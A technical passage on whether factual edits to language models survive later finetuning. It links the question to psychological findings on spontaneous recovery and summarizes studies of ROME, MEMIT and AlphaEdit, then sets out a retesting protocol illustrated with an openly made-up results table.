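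Filtering works only before training, and only if the developer can find the relevant documents. It could keep a rare private address out of a model, but not the location of the Eiffel Tower, which appears in too many texts. A developer who discovers the address in a finished model has to choose between suppressing it, distilling the model, and retraining without it.

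## Checking whether the edit lasts through further training

Developers often train a model further after editing it, for example to improve how it follows instructions or to teach it a company's documents. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome could fade during this training even if none of the new text mentions the Tower. One reason to expect this is that, in experiments on people and animals, newer learning is often less durable than the older learning it replaced.

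### How old answers come back

Someone who learns "house–rent" and then "house–lease" has trouble recalling "rent" at first, but may find it easier later without studying it again. Psychologists call this spontaneous recovery. In a 1940 experiment described in *Interference and Forgetting*, Arthur Melton and J. M. Irwin had people learn two similar lists and then relearn the first. This work led to the idea that people partly unlearn the first list while studying the second. Delprato explains that by 1968 most psychologists compared this unlearning to extinction, in which an animal stops responding to a signal that no longer leads to anything. On this view, "rent" comes to mind during the second list, turns out to be wrong, and weakens. Extinguished responses often return, so psychologists expected unlearned words to return too and looked for this recovery in word lists.

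In 1954 George Briggs showed people each cue and asked for the first answer that came to mind, at delays of up to 72 hours. As the delay grew, people gave more answers from the first list and fewer from the second. Leo Postman, Karen Stark and Janet Fraser argued in 1968 that people suppress the whole set of first-list answers while they learn the second list, and that the suppression wears off after they stop learning it.

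*A model for interference and forgetting* instead attributes the recovery to a change in context. In this model, recall depends on how much a person's present context overlaps with the context stored in each memory. Just after the second list, the present context still overlaps more with the memory of "lease", but this advantage shrinks as the context drifts. Suppose people give each answer in proportion to its strength. If "lease" has a strength of 8 and "rent" a strength of 2, they say "rent" 20 per cent of the time. If "lease" then falls to 3, they say "rent" 40 per cent of the time, although the memory of "rent" is no stronger than before.

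Animals show the same thing more clearly. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, a rat's extinguished fear of a tone can return after a delay, after a shock without the tone, or when the rat goes back to where it learned the fear. Mark Bouton argues that this happens because extinction adds a second memory, which competes with the first. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* reports that fear can also return in a place the animal has never seen, so the original memory carries over to new settings better than the extinction memory does. Researchers have found this effect of setting, called renewal, in humans, rodents and pigeons, according to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*.

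An edit resembles the second memory. The model learns it late, and often from a few sentences in one format, whereas it learned the old fact from many kinds of text. We should therefore expect later training to weaken the edit sooner than the old fact, and expect the edit to work best in settings like the one where it was made. If models also resemble people in how they forget, the old answer will return as the edit weakens.

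### Why a delay alone changes nothing

An edited model with frozen weights will give the same probabilities for the same prompt a year later. If a deployed model starts answering "Paris" again, the tester should look for a change in the weights, the system prompt or the surrounding software.

Text in a prompt does change a model's contextual memory, and Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, looked for spontaneous recovery there. Qiao mainly studied linear attention, a cheaper form of attention that keeps a running record of the text in a matrix, M, instead of looking back at every earlier token. In one version, DeltaNet, each new key k and value v change the record as follows:

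M′ = M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

Here β sets the size of the change. Qiao showed that this is the same rule as the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory in which animals learn from errors in their predictions. During extinction v is zero, so each update moves Mk closer to zero and erases the association. Psychologists no longer accept this account of extinction in animals, because extinguished responses return.

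The rule also shows why waiting doesn't help. If a is the key of the extinguished cue, a later item with key k and value v changes the response to that cue by β(v − Mk) times the overlap between k and a. If the keys don't overlap, the response doesn't change.

This proof doesn't cover overlapping keys or models with several layers, so Qiao also trained small models and tested them after a "delay" filled with other items. In two-layer DeltaNet models, 8.11 per cent of the original response seemed to return. But the models favoured the outcome given in the prompt whatever the cue, and some tests used positions beyond those in training. Qiao then added an unseen cue as a baseline and kept every test within the trained positions. Across 60 models in 20 settings, including some with ordinary attention, the largest average rise was 0.29 per cent. These models had at most two layers and learned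 only artificial tasks, so larger models could differ.

For knowledge in the weights, then, the nearest thing to a delay is more training.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that old facts can disappear and return while a model trains only on new ones. They taught a small transformer six facts, such as birthplace and employer, about each of 4,000 invented people. They split the possible answers for each type of fact into two halves, using one half for the 2,000 people in group A and the other for the 2,000 in group B. They then trained the model only on 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

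The model's accuracy on facts about group A soon fell from 100 to 12 per cent. It partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, then slowly declined. Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the right answer first among group A's possible answers for 86 per cent of the facts. It still held most of the old facts but ranked answers from the other half higher. When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy fell slowly and steadily.

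Palit and colleagues explained this with a much simpler memory that has only two layers of weights. Each fact has a key:

k = √α μ + √(1 − α) e

The direction μ is common to all facts, e is a random direction for one fact, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. In the transformer, questions such as "The hometown of [name] is" share wording in a similar way. The first layer turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. The memory then normalizes h (rescales it to a fixed length), and a second layer turns the result into a probability for each answer.

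Training on a new fact changes W₁, and this moves the hidden state of every fact with an overlapping key. The random parts of two keys hardly overlap, so the total overlap is close to α for any pair. Each old hidden state therefore moves at a rate of about

dh/dt = −α δ̄

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts, measured at their hidden states. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all move together, which the researchers call the common shift. At first the errors agree with one another, because every new answer lies in the same half and the model has yet to favour that half. The shift therefore pushes all facts towards group B's answers. Group A's facts lose out, but their positions relative to one another barely change.

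Normalization makes the collapse worse and later reverses it. A hidden state has a part that belongs to its own fact, of length σ, and a shared part, of length s. Because the total length is fixed, a larger shared part leaves less room for the individual part. If s grows from zero to equal σ, the individual part shrinks to 1/√2, or 71 per cent, of its former size. Whether s grows or shrinks depends on the sign of

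σγₛ − sγᵢ

where γₛ measures how much the shared direction helps the memory choose the right answers to the new facts, and γᵢ measures how much their individual parts help. Early in training the individual parts point to wrong answers, so γᵢ is negative and s grows. Later the memory has learned the new facts individually, and γᵢ becomes positive. By then γₛ is near zero, because the shared direction can select the correct half but not an answer within it. The shift now gets in the way of the new facts, so training shrinks it, and the old facts reappear as a side effect. Without normalization the term with γᵢ vanishes, and in the researchers' simulations the old facts never came back.

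Smaller changes to individual facts also build up throughout training. Nothing reverses them, and they cause the slow decline at the end. The researchers confirmed that the two effects are separate in the simple memory by removing the part of the weight change that acts along μ. At the lowest point, this raised accuracy on the old facts from 17 to 100 per cent. After about 1,000 steps, it raised accuracy from 55 to only 91 per cent, because by then the changes to individual facts had caused some of the loss.

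The collapse resembles Postman's account, in which people suppress a whole set of answers at once. But people recover the old answers after they stop learning the new list, whereas this model recovered them only because its training continued.

Palit and colleagues then tried OLMo 2 1B, an open language model trained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 real facts, of which the model got 87 per cent right. They trained it on new facts about either invented people, with randomly chosen employers, cities and languages, or real products and their manufacturers. They also tested the effect of removing the largest single component from the change in each weight matrix. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

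| New facts | Training step | New facts learned | Old facts | Old facts after removing the component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 3 | 28 | 77 |
| Invented people | 400 | 90 | 38 | 70 |
| Real products | 80 | 46 | 73 | 88 |
| Real products | 400 | 100 | 55 | 79 |

With invented people, the model's recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered and then declined again, whereas with real products it kept declining. The researchers suggest that a product's name hints at the kind of company that makes it, so the common shift stayed useful and training never reversed it. Most of the old product facts were still hidden rather than lost, since removing one component restored them, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect.

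The removal also made the model worse at the new facts, but it left the model knowing more of the old facts than undoing some of the training would have. In the run with real products, the model knew 34 per cent of the new facts and 88 per cent of the old ones after the removal. When ordinary training had first reached 34 per cent on the new facts, the model knew only 73 per cent of the old ones.

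This part of the study tested ordinary facts rather than edited ones, and used only one fairly small model. The two sets of new facts also differed in other ways besides the hints in their names. Still, a shift that affects many facts at once would probably affect an edited fact too, so someone who tests an edit during a temporary dip could wrongly conclude that it is gone.

### What later training does to an edit

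Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, made 50 edits to GPT-2 XL with several methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and then trained the edited models on other tasks. They removed any training text that shared key words with the edited facts. For comparison, they tracked 100 facts from the model's original training. Accuracy on these was about 80 per cent after editing and stayed there through the later training. In most cases the model kept a smaller share of its edits.

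In models edited with ROME, the unedited facts lasted better through the later training than the edited ones did. This was despite the models initially giving the new answers an average probability above 99 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent for the right answers to the unedited facts.

The format of the later training also mattered. ROME and MEMIT edits survived worst when the model trained on web pages, film reviews or instructions. But when it trained on short factual statements like those used for the edits, ROME's edits survived better than those of any other method. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties an edit to the format of its prompt, though they did not test this directly. Their explanation fits the expectation that an edit depends on its setting.

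Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, testing 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. Most edits became less reliable, but the size of the loss varied greatly. The table shows the success rate (%) of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits before and after training on common-sense questions. LoRA is a kind of finetuning that uses fewer computing resources. It trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

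| Model | Before | After LoRA | After full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

A developer therefore can't assume that edits will survive at the same rate in one model as in another. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. After LoRA training, for example, the success rate of 100 edits to Llama 2 fell by 35.4 points with AlphaEdit and 9.7 with MEMIT. AlphaEdit protects other facts by putting each edit in directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues think this may make the edits easier for later training to overwrite.

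Freezing some layers may help edits last, but the evidence conflicts. Wen and Zhang found that edits to an early layer of GPT-2 XL lasted as well as ordinary knowledge if later training changed only the last eight of its 48 layers. Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for Llama 2, where 72 of 100 edits still worked after training only the unedited layers, compared with 98 after training all the layers. However, in their main results for the same model, editing method and dataset, only 48 to 66 per cent of edits survived training all the layers. By those figures, freezing the edited layers would have helped slightly.

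### When neither answer comes back

When a newer answer fades from a person's memory, the one they learned first usually returns. After further training, edited models often give a third answer that is neither the original nor the edited one. Wen and Zhang used ROME to change the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple, and the edited model gave Apple a probability of 99.2 per cent. After two passes of training on unrelated web text, its top three answers were Intel (24.7 per cent), Nokia (14.7) and Google (8). The researchers saw the same tendency across their edits, and the model usually named something of the same type as the right answer.

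In a similar case, Cheng and colleagues edited a model to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris, and after further training it answered "London". They suggest that models often fall back on a more common word of the same kind. In another of their examples, the model returned from the edited answer, Poland, to the original one, India. They chose these examples by hand, so we don't know how common each outcome is.

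Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME erases the old fact well. This goes further than their evidence, since Holmov and colleagues used a mask to recover most of the original answers from ROME edits. A more cautious explanation is that later training weakens the edit until it no longer produces "Apple", but its remnants still interfere with "Microsoft". The model can then narrow the answer to a technology company but can't identify which one.

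Later training can make a failed edit work. Cheng and colleagues tried to change a model's answer for the native language of the writer Symeon of Polotsk from Russian to French. The model still output "Russian" after the edit, but it output "French" after finetuning. They suspect that other edits in the same batch had been blocking this one, and that finetuning removed those edits.

### Retesting the Tower during training

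The tester should train two copies of the model, one edited to put the Eiffel Tower in Rome and one unedited, on the same further text in the same order. The text should be what the developer plans to use, but with any mentions of the Tower removed, because they could teach the model "Paris" again. If the developer's data contain such mentions, a second run can include them.

At each test, the tester records:

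- the probabilities of Rome, Paris and a city the edit never involved, such as Madrid, along with whatever answer the model now ranks first
- the same answers in settings unlike the one used for the edit, such as a long chat, a translation or a piece of code
- accuracy on control facts, some with answers of the same type as those in the new training text and some with other types

A reasonable plan is to test every 10 or 20 steps until the model has learned the new material, and then at longer intervals until training ends. A single test planned in advance could miss the lowest point. In Palit's small transformer, that point came anywhere from step 34 to step 100, depending on the learning rate and batch size. Its timing followed the share of new facts learned more closely than the number of steps, and it came when the model knew 36 to 44 per cent of them. With only a quarter as many new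 people to learn, it came at 89 per cent.

One edit is too few to show a trend, so here are made-up results, in percentages, for 200 edits of the same kind.

| Training step | New answer | Old answer | Some other answer | Control facts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 1 | 1 | 95 |
| 60 | 41 | 2 | 57 | 38 |
| 400 | 86 | 3 | 11 | 89 |
| 3,000 | 55 | 4 | 41 | 86 |

The whole series of tests shows a temporary dip in both the edits and the control facts, followed by a lasting loss that mainly affected the edits. Testing only at step 60 would make it look as though the training had destroyed both, and testing only at step 400 would make the edits look nearly as durable as ordinary knowledge. The tester should also track each edit separately, because an average can hide the loss of some edits if others have started working.

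The unedited copy helps explain the other answers. If the unedited copy also starts answering "London", the new training text is probably responsible. If it still answers "Paris" while the edited copy answers "London", the remains of the edit are the more likely cause. If the edited copy goes back to "Paris", the edit had probably been masking the old answer, and other masked facts will probably return too.

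If edits fade, the simplest remedy is to make them after all other training is finished, then repeat the earlier checks on the finished model. When that isn't possible, the developer can include varied statements of the new fact in the later training text. Mixing in a sample of unrelated old facts helps less with the facts outside the sample. In Palit's simple memory, repeating 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17 to 50 per cent, but their final accuracy only from 54 to 62 per cent.
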